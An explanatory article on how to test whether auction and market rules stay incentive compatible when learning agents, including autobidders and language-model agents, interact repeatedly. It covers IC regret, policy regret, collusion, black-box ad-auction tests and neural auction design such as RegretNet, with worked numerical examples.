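# Testing incentive compatibility of learned AI agents in repeated interaction

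## What incentive compatibility means when the participants learn

A set of rules is incentive compatible when each participant does best by reporting honestly, or by acting as the rules intend. Whoever runs the auction, vote or kidney exchange can then trust the reports. The idea goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, and the theory that grew from it assumes that participants work out their best move and then play it. In some markets, software agents now bid for advertising space, set prices and trade in the participants' place, and many of them learn what to do from experience over thousands of rounds against the same opponents. A proof that honesty is the best strategy does not guarantee that such an agent will learn to be honest, and a proof about a single round may not hold when the same participants interact repeatedly.

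A mechanism is a rule that turns the participants' reports or actions into an outcome and payments. In an auction, the reports are bids and the outcome is who gets the item. A participant's type is what it privately knows or wants, such as the value it puts on the item, and a misreport is a report that differs from the true type. In the monograph *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) writes a mechanism as two functions: f picks the outcome from the reports, and t sets each participant's payment. A participant of type θ who reports r then receives u(f(r, other reports), θ) − t(r, other reports). For a given set of reports, θ affects only how much the participant values the outcome, but the participant can manipulate r, which affects both the outcome and its payment.

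A mechanism is strategy-proof when honest reporting is optimal for each participant whatever the others do. Average-case (Bayesian) incentive compatibility requires only that honest reporting be optimal on average over the others' possible types, provided the others are honest too. Every strategy-proof mechanism meets this condition, but the reverse does not hold.

### Honest bids in two kinds of auction

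In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and the highest rival bid is 7. An honest bid of 10 wins the item for 7, a gain of 3. A bid of 12 gives the same result, while a bid of 5 loses the auction and gains nothing. Overbidding can do harm when the bidder's value is below the rival bid. If the bidder values the item at 5 but bids 8, they win, pay 7 and lose 2, whereas an honest bid of 5 would have lost the auction and cost nothing.

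Garrido-Merchán, who works through these cases, explains that the bid determines only whether the bidder wins, not what it pays. An honest bid wins exactly when the price is below the bidder's value, which is when winning is worthwhile. This holds whatever the rivals believe and however they chose their bids, so the auction is strategy-proof.

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and the argument collapses. With the same value of 10 and the same rival bid of 7, the gains are:

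| Bid | Gain in a second-price auction | Gain in a first-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 (honest) | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 | −2 |

Honest bidding in a first-price auction always earns zero, so bidders shade, meaning that they bid below their value. How far they should shade depends on how the others bid. Suppose there are two bidders, each with a value equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and one of them bids half its value. If the other has value v, a bid of b, up to one half, wins with probability 2b and earns v − b when it wins. The expected gain is 2b(v − b), which is highest at b = v/2, so the best reply is also to bid half one's value. With n bidders, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n times the value, so bidders shade less as n grows.

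A small change to this auction makes it incentive compatible on average but not strategy-proof. The two bidders report their values, and the higher reporter wins the item and pays half of its report. Against an honest rival, a report of r wins with probability r and earns r(v − r/2) on average, which peaks at r = v. Honesty is now optimal on average because the payment rule already includes the discount a bidder would otherwise seek by underreporting. But if a bidder with a value of 0.8 learned that its rival had reported 0.2, it would report slightly more than 0.2 and pay about 0.1 instead of 0.4. Repeated play can give learners roughly this kind of knowledge about one another. The average-case guarantee also assumes that everyone else reports honestly, which learners partway through training do not reliably do. A strategy-proof rule is therefore much safer for learners.

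### Two kinds of regret

Taken as a yes-or-no property, incentive compatibility lumps together rules that differ a great deal. Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019), in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, compare a first-price auction with a second-price auction whose reserve price (the least the seller will accept) is half the highest bid. Neither is incentive compatible, yet the first-price auction is in some sense worse. To capture the difference they use IC regret, the most a participant could gain by misreporting instead of reporting honestly, a quantity that a bidder can estimate from outside an auction by trying different bids. For a bidder with value v,

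IC regret(v) = max over b of E( u(b, b′) − u(v, b′) ),

where b′ stands for the other bids, u for the bidder's gain given its true value, and E for the average over the other bids. An incentive-compatible mechanism has an IC regret of zero.

IC regret is averaged over the other bids, so a measured value depends on how the rivals bid as well as on the rules. In the two-person first-price auction above, a bidder with a value of 0.8 has an IC regret of 0.32 if the rival halves its bids, and 0.16 if the rival bids honestly. Strategy-proof rules are the exception, since their IC regret is zero against any rivals.

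Machine learning has a different regret, and the shared word causes trouble. Learning regret compares what a learner earned over T rounds with what the best single action, repeated throughout, would have earned against the same moves by the others:

Learning regret(T) = max over a of Σₜ ( u(a, oₜ) − u(aₜ, oₜ) ),

where aₜ is the learner's action in round t and oₜ is what the others did in that round. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average learning regret per round goes to zero.

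IC regret measures a weakness in the rules, while learning regret measures a shortfall in one learner's play, so either can be positive when the other is zero. A learner that has found the right amount of shading in a first-price auction has no learning regret, but the auction's IC regret is unchanged. In a second-price auction, which has no IC regret, a learner can still accumulate learning regret by bidding badly in its first rounds.

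### How repetition breaks an honest rule

A lone bidder values an item at 10 in each of two second-price rounds. The bidder wins whenever its bid meets the reserve price, and pays the reserve. The seller sets the reserve at 2 in the first round and at 80% of the bidder's first bid in the second.

An honest bidder wins the first round at a price of 2, gaining 8, and then wins the second at the reserve of 8, gaining 2, for a total of 10. A first bid of 5 also gains 8, but it lowers the second reserve to 4, so the bidder gains 6 in the second round and the total is 14. In general, a first bid of b, if it is at least 2, earns 18 − 0.8b over the two rounds. The best first bid is therefore 2, for a total of 16.4, so the IC regret of the two-round mechanism at this value is 6.4. Each round is strategy-proof by itself, but the two-round mechanism is not, because the first bid sets the price that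 the same bidder pays in the second round.

Competition weakens the incentive to underbid. Suppose an honest rival with a value of 7 joins both rounds, and the second reserve is still 80% of the original bidder's first bid. Bidding honestly now earns the original bidder 3 + 2 = 5. A first bid of 5 loses the first round and earns only 3 in total, so it is now worse than bidding honestly. A first bid of 8 still earns 3 + 3 = 6. A bidder who does not know the rival's bid therefore risks losing the first round by shading, and shading usually carries this risk. *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* (2024) describes buyers who risk losing an item early in order to mislead a learning seller into lower prices later.

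Sellers of advertising have good reason to base reserves on past bids, which are their best evidence of what advertisers will pay. *Explicit shading strategies for repeated truthful auctions* (Abeille, Calauzenes and colleagues, 2018) models a seller who treats past bids as honest values and picks the auction that would maximise revenue if they were. It proves that, under fairly mild conditions on the values, a bidder who understands this gains by scaling down, or shading, every bid. For two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1, the paper's formula implies that a bidder who cuts all bids by 1% raises their average gain by roughly 2%. The incentive weakens as the number of bidders grows. If all bidders shade in equilibrium, they get the payoffs of a first-price auction without a reserve, so the seller gains nothing from the optimisation.

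Honest bidding is optimal when the seller fixes a constant reserve before any bid arrives. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, prove that under standard assumptions such a reserve also earns the most revenue, as long as the seller knows the distribution of values. For a seller who does not know whether the items are of a high-value or a low-value kind, they propose learning from the bids, with a reserve that jumps once, permanently, if any bid passes a preset threshold. In their numerical examples, this raised revenue by up to 23% over a fixed reserve, but it makes honesty only approximately optimal. They call a mechanism ε-incentive compatible when a bidder who is honest among honest rivals gives up at most ε per round of participation, relative to the best response. A stricter, dynamic version requires that, with high probability, honesty remain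 nearly optimal in later rounds, as bidders see more of the auction.

Repetition can also cause trouble when the seller learns nothing and the rules never change. In *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, Doval and Smolin (2025) study participants who learn about the state of the world from the outcomes they receive as a fixed mechanism is used repeatedly. They require the mechanism to stay incentive compatible given everything its repeated use reveals, which limits the designer's ability to exploit participants' ignorance of the state. They show that when values are private, the designer does best with full transparency.

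Learning regret does not capture any of this. The honest bidder in the two-round example faced reserves of 2 and 8 and earned 10. No fixed bid earns more against those reserves, so the honest bidder has zero learning regret despite missing out on 6.4. The formula assumes the second reserve would have been 8 whatever the first bid. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) introduced policy regret to fix this. Policy regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy, taking into account the reactions that policy would have provoked. The honest bidder's policy regret is 6.4, because bidding 2 in both rounds would have earned 16.4.

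Policy regret is much harder to reduce. The 2012 paper proves that no algorithm can make average policy regret per round shrink to zero against every opponent that reacts, but some algorithms can do so against opponents with limited memory, such as the 80% rule, which has a memory of one round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that against some opponents a learner's average learning regret can shrink to zero while its policy regret grows by a constant amount per round, and that the reverse can also happen. More recent work, such as *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), treats policy regret as the natural benchmark wherever the other side adapts.

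### Three questions that often run together

Honest or dishonest bidding by AI agents may reflect any of three things: whether the rules reward honesty, whether a given learner finds the profitable deviation, and whether several learners can gain jointly when none can gain alone. Arithmetic like that above settles the first, at least when the rules are public and simple, but the other two depend on the agents.

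A learner may well miss a profitable deviation. In the two-round example, a learner that treats each round as a separate auction will never connect a low first bid with a low second reserve. It will bid honestly only because it misses this link, and a more far-sighted learner would stop bidding honestly under the same rules. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) in simulated markets. The models learned behavior that their training rivals rewarded, but only behavior they readily tried. None discovered a price war that would have been profitable in the long run. When Tran and Yu forced the price war into training, the models did learn it, though mostly only for situations like those in which it had been forced.

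This also creates problems for designers. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) warns that, in a marketplace where language models act as sellers, a penalty tuned against a perfectly rational seller may not influence a model whose behaviour changes with the wording of its prompt. Learners can also fail to discover that honesty is in their interest. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) studies schemes that reward people or programs for truthful reports when nobody can check the truth directly. Whether agents converge to truth-telling in these schemes depends on which learning algorithm they run.

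Strategy-proofness protects only against participants who act alone, so participants may still gain by acting together. Toulis and Parkes (2014), in *Long-term causal effects of economic mechanisms on agent incentives*, give the standard example, in which one bidder in a second-price auction bids high while the others hold back. Suppose bidder A values the item at 10, bidder B values it at 7, and there is no reserve price. If both bid honestly, A gains 3 and B gains nothing, and neither can do better alone. If B stays out, A pays nothing and gains 10, and the seller loses the 7 it would have received.

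In a single auction, B needs a side payment to profit from this. Over many rounds, the two can simply take turns. A then gains 10 every other round, an average of 5 instead of 3, and B gains 7 every other round, an average of 3.5 instead of 0. On B's turn, A could bid honestly, win at 7 and gain an extra 3. But if B would respond by bidding honestly in every later round, A does better to keep taking turns, even without a contract, as long as it values a gain in the next round at 3/7 or more of the same gain now.

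Which learners could sustain this arrangement depends on what they measure. A no-regret learner in A's position would break it, because learning regret ignores B's reaction, and a constant bid of 10 against B's past bids would have earned 13 every two rounds instead of 10. No-regret learners could sustain the cruder pattern in which B always stays out. B's bids would have lost anyway, so neither bidder has any learning regret, and the seller still gets nothing.

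Collusion, in the broad sense, is any conduct by which two or more agents jointly gain by defeating the purpose of the rules, with or without an explicit agreement. A familiar example is sellers keeping prices high together. Tran and Yu use the word more narrowly, for an outcome that holds because cheating brings punishment. The narrower definition is useful in practice because agents that misread their market can produce the same high prices as a cartel, but the remedy is different.

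### Tests on the agents themselves

Toulis and Parkes made an early call for testing incentives empirically and over the long run. They argued that proofs about incentives rely on assumptions that are strong or untestable in practice, namely that participants are rational and do not collude, and that the theorist has modelled their types and interactions correctly. They proposed randomly assigning participants to one of two mechanisms and comparing the shares who report truthfully after behaviour has had time to settle. They applied this to hospitals in kidney exchanges, where the experimenter cannot observe whether a report is truthful. They therefore inferred truthfulness with a statistical model, and used game theory to extrapolate from early rounds to the long-run effect. With AI agents, the experimenter can often check truthfulness directly by giving the agent its value and comparing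 that value with the bid.

In a best-response test, the experimenter holds the other agents fixed, searches for one agent's most profitable deviation, and measures how much that agent gains. When the agents report honestly, the test directly estimates how much one of them could gain by misreporting.

In a forced-deviation test, the experimenter makes one trained agent depart from its strategy for a round and watches how the others respond. Tran and Yu do this in a copy of a running market. The copy uses the same random draws as the original, so they can attribute a difference between the two to the deviation.

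Cross-play pairs an agent with partners it did not train with. Researchers typically test every pairing of independently trained agents with no further learning, as in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026). This shows whether an agent's behaviour depends on its partner. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) raises the concern that agents' conventions might work only with their own copies.

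A best-response search that finds no profitable deviation is weak evidence that none exists. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) puts the limit for computing a best response exactly at around the size of two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has some 10¹⁴ decision points. In larger games the experimenter has to train an exploiter, an agent whose only job is to profit from the others, and like any learner it can miss profitable deviations. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which trained exploiters against fixed versions of a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, therefore treats the gain they found as a lower bound on the largest possible gain. Running several different searches tightens the bound. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) builds three exploiters by three methods and keeps the best result, which may still fall short of the true maximum. How long an exploiter takes to succeed is also worth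 recording, as *Approximate exploitability* suggests, because an ordinary learner may never find a deviation that takes enormous effort to discover.

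## Ad auctions probed from the outside

Searching for profitable deviations is easier in an auction than in most games, because a deviation is a different bid. An advertiser who enters thousands of auctions a day can try many bids and see what each one earns. Advertisers have good reason to do this, since they cannot see the code that picks the winner and sets the price. Deng (2020), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design in Complex Environments*, notes that ad exchanges may advise advertisers on how to bid, but that advertisers want to check whether the advice serves their interests. In a true second-price auction, the price should have no fixed relation to the winner's bid, but NextRoll's *second price auctions* (2018) describes an exchange that often charged the company, a buyer of ad space, roughly 90% of its bid.

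### Two honest auctions in a row

Even accurate descriptions of each auction may not be enough to establish incentive compatibility. Many advertisers buy through a demand-side platform, an intermediary that runs an auction among its clients and enters the winner in the publisher's auction. *Envy, Regret, and Social Welfare Loss* (Colini-Baldeschi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2019) points out that both auctions can be incentive compatible in isolation but not in combination.

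Suppose advertiser A values a slot at 10. The next-highest bid among the platform's clients is 7, and the highest outside bid at the publisher is 5. Both auctions are second-price, and each collects its own price. If A bids its true value, it pays 7 and then 5, a total of 12 for a slot worth 10. Winning the first auction is worth only 5 to A, because the second will charge another 5, so A would do better to bid below 7 and drop out. If A paid only the higher of the two prices, bidding its true value would be optimal again. Which payment rule applies depends on both companies' code, which the advertiser can't see.

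Platforms have their own reasons to measure incentives. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues mention bugs, limits on running time and unforeseen interactions between layers of the system. Feng and colleagues add that demand-side platforms commonly manage a client's budget by scaling all its bids by one factor, which is optimal only if the individual auctions are incentive compatible.

### Measuring IC regret by bidding

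The method that Feng and colleagues propose needs only black-box access, meaning that the bidder sees whether it won and what it paid. Each round has four steps:

1. The bidder takes n auctions and splits them at random into m + 1 equal blocks.
2. It bids its true value v throughout one block, and a different test bid throughout each of the others.
3. For each block it records the share of auctions won, g, and the average payment per auction, p, counting lost auctions as zero. The average gain is g·v − p.
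4. It subtracts the honest block's gain from the best test block's gain. The difference is the round's estimate of IC regret.

The random split means that every block faces the same mix of rivals on average. Here is an invented example for a bidder with a value of 8:

| Bid | Share won | Average price when winning | Average gain per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.64 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 40% | 3.28 | 1.89 |
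| 6 | 60% | 4.92 | 1.85 |
| 8 (honest) | 80% | 6.56 | 1.15 |

The gain is the share won times the difference between 8 and the average price. A bid of 4 gives the largest gain, and the estimated IC regret is 1.89 − 1.15 = 0.74 per auction.

These figures come from a second-price auction with a hidden reserve at 80% of the bidder's own bid, where the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The best possible bid is about 4.88, which earns 1.95, so the true IC regret is 0.80, and testing only a coarse set of bids missed 0.06 of it. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.08 with 1,000 auctions per bid, but about 0.76 with only 10, which is nearly as large as the regret itself.

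Prices alone would not have shown whether the auctions were incentive compatible, because the average price also rises with the bid in an ordinary second-price auction. Against the same rivals, it rises from 2 for a bid of 4 to 4 for a bid of 8, since the larger bid also wins against higher rival bids.

With hundreds of possible bids, an even split would waste most auctions on poor ones. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which a learner must divide its trials between options that have done well and options it knows little about. Their algorithm, REGRET-UCB, gives each bid b a score in round t:

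score(b) = ĝ(b)·v − p̂(b) + 2U √( 2(m + 1) ln t / (k_b · n) ).

The first two terms are the bid's estimated gain so far. The last is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the bid is used in more rounds (k_b is the number so far). U is a limit on how large a gain or loss can be. The algorithm tests the m bids with the highest scores, updates its estimates and repeats.

After T rounds with a set B of possible bids, the average estimate falls short of the true IC regret by at most an amount of order

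(|B|/T) · ( ln T/n + √(ln T/n) ).

More rounds and more auctions per round both reduce the error, while a finer set of bids increases it. The error is a form of learning regret that the tester incurs by spending rounds on bids that were not the best. Testing for profitable misreports is also a way to learn them, and Feng and colleagues note that an advertiser could use the same algorithm simply to maximise its profit.

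The bound covers only one direction of error. The estimate takes the best result from several noisy blocks, and that result tends to overstate how good the block is. Even a perfectly incentive-compatible auction can therefore show a positive IC regret. A tester should retest a promising bid on fresh auctions before drawing a conclusion.

A demand-side platform has a harder task, because it wants to know the worst IC regret over all the values its clients might have. It can reuse its data instead of running more auctions, since win rates and prices depend on the bid and not on the value behind it. Using the figures in the table, a bidder with a value of 6 would gain 0.65 by bidding honestly and 1.09 by bidding 4, so that bidder's estimated IC regret is 0.44. Searching over values as well as bids weakens the guarantee by replacing ln T/n in the bound with |B| ln T/n.

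Feng and colleagues tested REGRET-UCB in simulated generalized second-price auctions, which sell several ad slots at once. The highest bidder gets the best slot, the second-highest gets the next best, and so on, and each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click. The simulations had 5 slots, 20 rival bidders and 1,000 possible bids. REGRET-UCB had smaller errors than methods that chose bids at random or usually repeated the bids that had done best. With 1,024 auctions per round, eight blocks worked best for a known value and four for the platform's problem. With too many blocks, each had too few auctions to give a reliable average.

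### When the seller learns from the test

All of this assumes that the auctions a bidder faces come from one fixed distribution, regardless of the bidder's past behavior. Feng and colleagues leave the case of changing auctions open. The assumption fails when a seller bases reserve prices on past bids, as in the earlier two-round example, and the test can then give the opposite of the right answer.

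Suppose an advertiser values every slot at 10 and has no rivals, and the seller sets each day's reserve at 80% of the previous day's average bid. If the advertiser always bids its true value of 10, the reserve settles at 8 and it gains 2 per auction. If it always bids 5, the reserve settles at 4 and it gains 6. Suppose it instead tests the two bids by using each in a random half of the auctions. The average bid is then 7.5, so the reserve settles at 6, and the bids of 10 gain 4 each while the bids of 5 all lose. Bidding honestly appears to earn 4 more per auction, although it earns 4 less when each bid is used all the time. The random split causes this error because both halves share a reserve, so the low bids reduce the price that the honest bids pay.

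Lahaie, Munoz Medina and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, found the same weakness using real auction data. They report that randomly split tests for this kind of seller are bound to be inconclusive unless the split matches the groups of auctions for which the seller computes separate reserves. If the seller in the example set a separate reserve for each website, the advertiser could bid 10 on some sites and 5 on others, and would correctly observe gains of 2 and 6. But the advertiser has to know or guess how the seller groups its auctions.

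How a tester changes its bids also matters. Lahaie and colleagues show that adding a fixed amount to every bid can lower the seller's best reserve. Suppose half of a lone bidder's bids are 1 and half are 3. A reserve of 3 earns the seller 1.5 per auction and a reserve of 1 earns only 1, so the seller picks 3. If the bidder adds 1.5 to every bid, the bids become 2.5 and 4.5. A reserve of 2.5 now earns 2.5 and a reserve of 4.5 earns 2.25, so the seller lowers the reserve from 3 to 2.5. A tester who expected higher bids to raise the reserve would misread this result. Lahaie and colleagues prove that the reserve can fall this way unless the bid distribution has a monotone hazard rate, as uniform and normal distributions do.

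*Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (Deng and Lahaie, 2019) splits the problem into two conditions. Each auction must be incentive compatible in the usual sense, and a bidder's expected gain from honest bidding today must not depend on its past bids. Together, these conditions make honest bidding optimal over time, however much the bidder discounts the future. The seller above violates the second condition, since an honest bid gains the bidder 2 after a day of bidding 10 and 6 after a day of bidding 5. Deng and Lahaie test both conditions on the same traffic, and their second test can detect a delay between a bid and the seller's response. On data from a major exchange, the tests could pick out first-price and second-price auctions with reserves based on past bids.

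A negative result is harder to interpret. In *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues warn that a seller's other business rules may also constrain its reserve prices, making it harder for a buyer to detect that the seller is using the buyer's bids against it.

### Estimating the gain from sampled types

A platform that knows its own rules can simulate a misreport instead of paying for it. What it usually lacks is the distribution of participants' types. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, show how far it can get with a sample. They draw N sets of types for the other participants, lay a grid over one participant's possible types and reports, and compute

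estimate = max over θ, r on the grid of (1/N) Σⱼ ( u(θ, r, sⱼ) − u(θ, θ, sⱼ) ),

where θ is the true type, r the report, sⱼ the j-th set of sampled types and u the participant's gain. This estimates the largest IC regret that any type has when the others are honest.

A grid of bids can badly underestimate the best available payoff, because auction payoffs jump when a bid overtakes a rival's. Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with a first-price auction, a bidder with a value of 1 and a grid of 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. If the sampled rival bids are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best grid bid earns an average of 0.25, close to the true maximum of 0.30. If the rival bids all lie between 0.775 and 0.85, bidding slightly above 0.85 earns about 0.15, but every bid on the grid earns zero, so the estimated IC regret would also be zero.

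Their guarantee therefore depends on how spread out the jumps are. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true maximum is no more than the estimate plus

4Lw + 8k/N + 2√( (2d/N) ln(eN/d) ) + 2√( (1/2N) ln(2n/δ) ).

The first two terms bound the error from checking only grid points, where w is the grid spacing, L is the steepest slope of the payoff between jumps, and k is the largest number of samples whose jumps fall within a distance w of any one point. The last two terms bound the sampling error for n participants. The pseudo-dimension, d, measures how complicated the payoff functions are, and is 2 for a first-price auction of one item.

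Balcan and colleagues apply this to six kinds of auction. In the table, κ is the highest density of any participant's type distribution, so a large κ means types may cluster tightly. The error bounds omit constants and logarithms.

| Auction | Order of the error bound |
|---|---|
| First-price, one item | (1/κ + n)/√N |
| First-price, bids on bundles of ℓ items | (1/κ + (n + 1)^(2ℓ) √ℓ)/√N |
| Generalized second-price | (1/κ + n^(3/2))/√N |
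| Discriminatory, m identical units (winners pay their own bids) | (1/κ + nm²)/√N |
| Uniform-price, m identical units (all pay one price per unit) | (1/κ + nm²)/√N |
| Second-price with spiteful bidders, who dislike others' gains | (1/κ + n)/√N |

The guarantee is conservative even in the simplest case. For two bidders in a first-price auction, with δ at 0.05, the sampling terms come to about 0.15 for 10,000 samples and 0.02 for a million. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 0.25. For bundles, the bound soon becomes useless. With five bidders and three items, N would have to exceed six billion for the second part of the bound to fall to 1, the largest payoff in the model.

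The samples must also be of true types. Logs from a running first-price auction cannot be used because they contain shaded bids. The method suits an exchange considering a move from second-price to first-price auctions, because its old logs should contain roughly honest bids. The method cannot measure how far a mechanism is from being strategy-proof, because that depends on the worst case over everything the others might report, which cannot be determined from a sample.

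### When envy can replace the search

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues use a bidder's envy as a proxy for its IC regret. Envy is how much more the bidder would gain from another bidder's slot, at the price the other bidder pays, than from its own. Measuring it takes only one run of the auction, in which the bidder bids truthfully.

Suppose a generalized second-price auction has a top slot that brings 10 clicks and a lower slot that brings 8. Three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 3, and bid honestly. The first gets the top slot at 8 per click and gains 20. The second gets the lower slot at 3 per click. The first advertiser would have gained 56 from the lower slot at that price, so its envy is 36. Its IC regret is also 36, because it could have got that slot at the same price by bidding 7.

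This works because the price of a lower slot depends only on bids further down, which do not change when a bidder moves into it. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that envy is at least as large as IC regret if each payment depends only on lower bids and the price difference between neighbouring slots is large enough. The two are equal when no bids tie. These conditions hold for generalized second-price auctions and for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, a strategy-proof rule that charges each winner for the loss it imposes on the others.

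Outside this class, using envy to detect incentives to misreport can produce both false negatives and false positives. In a first-price auction with honest bids of 10 and 8, the winner could save almost 2 by bidding just above 8, yet it envies nobody, since the loser gets nothing. A false positive can occur in a second-price auction with personal reserves of 1 and 5, where both bidders value the item at 3 and bid 3. The first wins at a price of 1 and the second has an envy of 2, but no bid could have earned the second bidder anything. A platform can tolerate this kind of false positive more easily than a missed incentive to misreport.

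Envy can still help predict IC regret where the proof does not apply. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues simulated auctions that assigned slots by a simple, imperfect rule, and trained three kinds of model to predict IC regret. Models that used envy explained 78% to 86% of the variation, compared with 47% to 77% for models that used values and prices. In *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility*, Deng, Lahaie and colleagues (2020) offer another alternative to IC regret. A platform can compute their metric from simulated auctions without a complicated search for the best misreport.

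### When software places the bids

Many advertisers no longer choose their bids. They give the ad platform a goal, such as a maximum average cost per sale, and its autobidder bids for them. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, study autobidders that win as much value as they can while keeping total spending within a limit set by that value. Each one scales all its bids up or down together. When one bidder changes its bids in a second-price auction, the prices that others pay change too. The others then adjust all their bids, which spreads the effects across the market, so a tester can no longer hold the rivals fixed.

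Li and Tang describe a small market in which a test's result would depend on history. Bidder 1 values two items at 2 and 1, and bidder 2 values them at 1 and 2. Each may spend up to the total value of the items it wins. If both double their bids, each wins its favourite item, worth 2, and pays 2. But if bidder 1 triples its bids while bidder 2 bids its values, bidder 1 wins both items, worth 3 to it, and pays 3. Bidder 2 wins nothing and cannot afford its favourite item, which is worth 2 to it but would now cost 3. The reverse outcome, in which bidder 2 wins both items, is equally stable. An advertiser might change its instructions, see its winnings fall from 3 to 0, and blame the change when the market had only moved from one stable state to another.

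Platforms face a similar problem when they compare two auction rules by applying each to a random half of users. An autobidder that overspends under one rule must lower its bids under both, so the control group changes too. Li and Tang found such biases throughout their simulated second-price markets, and warn that these biases can easily lead to wrong decisions. In their model, first-price auctions avoid the problem when the platform splits users, but not when it splits advertisers.

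When an auction has several stable outcomes, a gain from misreporting can be defined in more than one way. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, criticise an earlier definition of incentive compatibility that requires the worst outcome after an honest instruction to be at least as good as the best outcome after a false one, a test that second-price auctions fail. They instead compare the worst outcomes of honest and false instructions with each other, and do the same for the best outcomes. They prove that second-price auctions pass both tests when advertisers report a target cost and autobidders may choose each bid separately.

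Li and Tang nevertheless construct a second-price market in which an advertiser wins more by understating the cost it will accept. The two results are compatible because Li and Tang follow one path of adjustment from one stable outcome to another, while Liaw and Zhu compare only the extremes. Li and Tang's example also involves at least four bidders who scale all their bids together, and Liaw and Zhu's proof for such autobidders covers only two advertisers.

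## Neural networks trained to find profitable misreports

A tester can automate the search for profitable misreports by training a learner to misreport and measuring how much it gains. Researchers have used this idea to design auctions and to compare voting rules. In the auction work, a neural network sets the rules, a search looks for profitable misreports, and training adjusts the network until the search finds almost none.

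### Auctions designed by neural networks

Roger Myerson worked out the revenue-maximising auction for a single item in 1981. For decades afterwards, theorists could not do the same for several items, even with only two bidders and two items. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) uses a neural network called RegretNet to search for such auctions. One part of the network takes everyone's bids and outputs each bidder's chance of winning each item. Another part sets each bidder's payment as a fraction of what its expected winnings are worth according to its own bid, so an honest bidder never pays more than its expected winnings are worth to it.

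Nothing in this structure makes honesty optimal. Training has to bring that about by reducing IC regret, in a stricter form than the one used for ad auctions above:

IC regret = E( max over b of [ u(b, b′) − u(v, b′) ] ).

The maximum is now taken inside the average, as if the bidder saw the other bids b′ before choosing its lie. If every combination of values is possible, this quantity is zero only when the auction is strategy-proof. In the earlier auction, where the higher of two reporters pays half its report, a bidder with a value of 0.8 gains nothing on average from any single misreport, but if it could see the rival's honest report first, it would gain an average of 0.23 by lying.

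Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of 128 sets of bidders' values and treat them as honest bids.
2. For each bidder in each set, hold the other bids fixed and look for a profitable misreport. The search works out which small change to the bid would raise the bidder's gain fastest, makes that change, and repeats this 25 times.
3. Subtract the honest gain from the gain at the misreport, and average over the batch. The result, Rᵢ, estimates bidder i's IC regret.
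4. Adjust the network slightly to reduce

   loss = −revenue + Σᵢ λᵢRᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σᵢ Rᵢ)².

The weights λᵢ and ρ determine how heavily training penalizes IC regret. Every 100 batches, training raises each λᵢ in proportion to the remaining IC regret, so the penalty keeps growing as long as the search finds profitable misreports. The search uses gradients computed through the network, which requires far more access than an advertiser has when it sees only wins and prices.

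For the final test, Dütting and colleagues searched much harder for profitable misreports, taking 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting bids, on 10,000 new sets of values. In the simplest case, a single bidder values each of two items between 0 and 1. RegretNet earned 0.554, compared with 0.550 for the best strategy-proof auction, and its estimated IC regret was below 0.001. Dütting and colleagues explain that RegretNet could beat the optimum only because it was not quite strategy-proof.

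### What a weak search misses

A search that improves a misreport in small steps can stop at a local maximum. Suppose a bidder values two items at 0.8 and 0.7, and an honest report wins both for 1.1, a gain of 0.4. Reporting slightly less lowers the price to 1.08. Through some quirk of training, a report of 0.1 and 0.9 would win both items for 0.6, a gain of 0.9. A search that starts near the honest report reaches a gain of 0.42 and stops there, because every small change lowers the gain. The estimated IC regret is then 0.02, while the true value is 0.5.

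The error also distorts training. The network is penalized only for misreports that the search finds, so it can gain revenue from undetected violations without penalty. Testing more sets of values does not help. Sampling guarantees like those of Balcan and colleagues limit the error from checking only some types, but this error lies in the search carried out for each type, and *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) points out that no such bound can repair it.

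You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, measured how large this error is in practice. They took published auction networks, first tested each with its own original search settings, and then applied a stronger search. RegretFormer comes from *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), and ALGnet trains its auctioneer in a game against a misreporter. These are the results for three bidders and ten items, with each value between 0 and 1:

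| Network | Original search (starts × steps) | IC regret, original search | IC regret, stronger search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 × 2,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 300 × 300 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 1 × 1,000 | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

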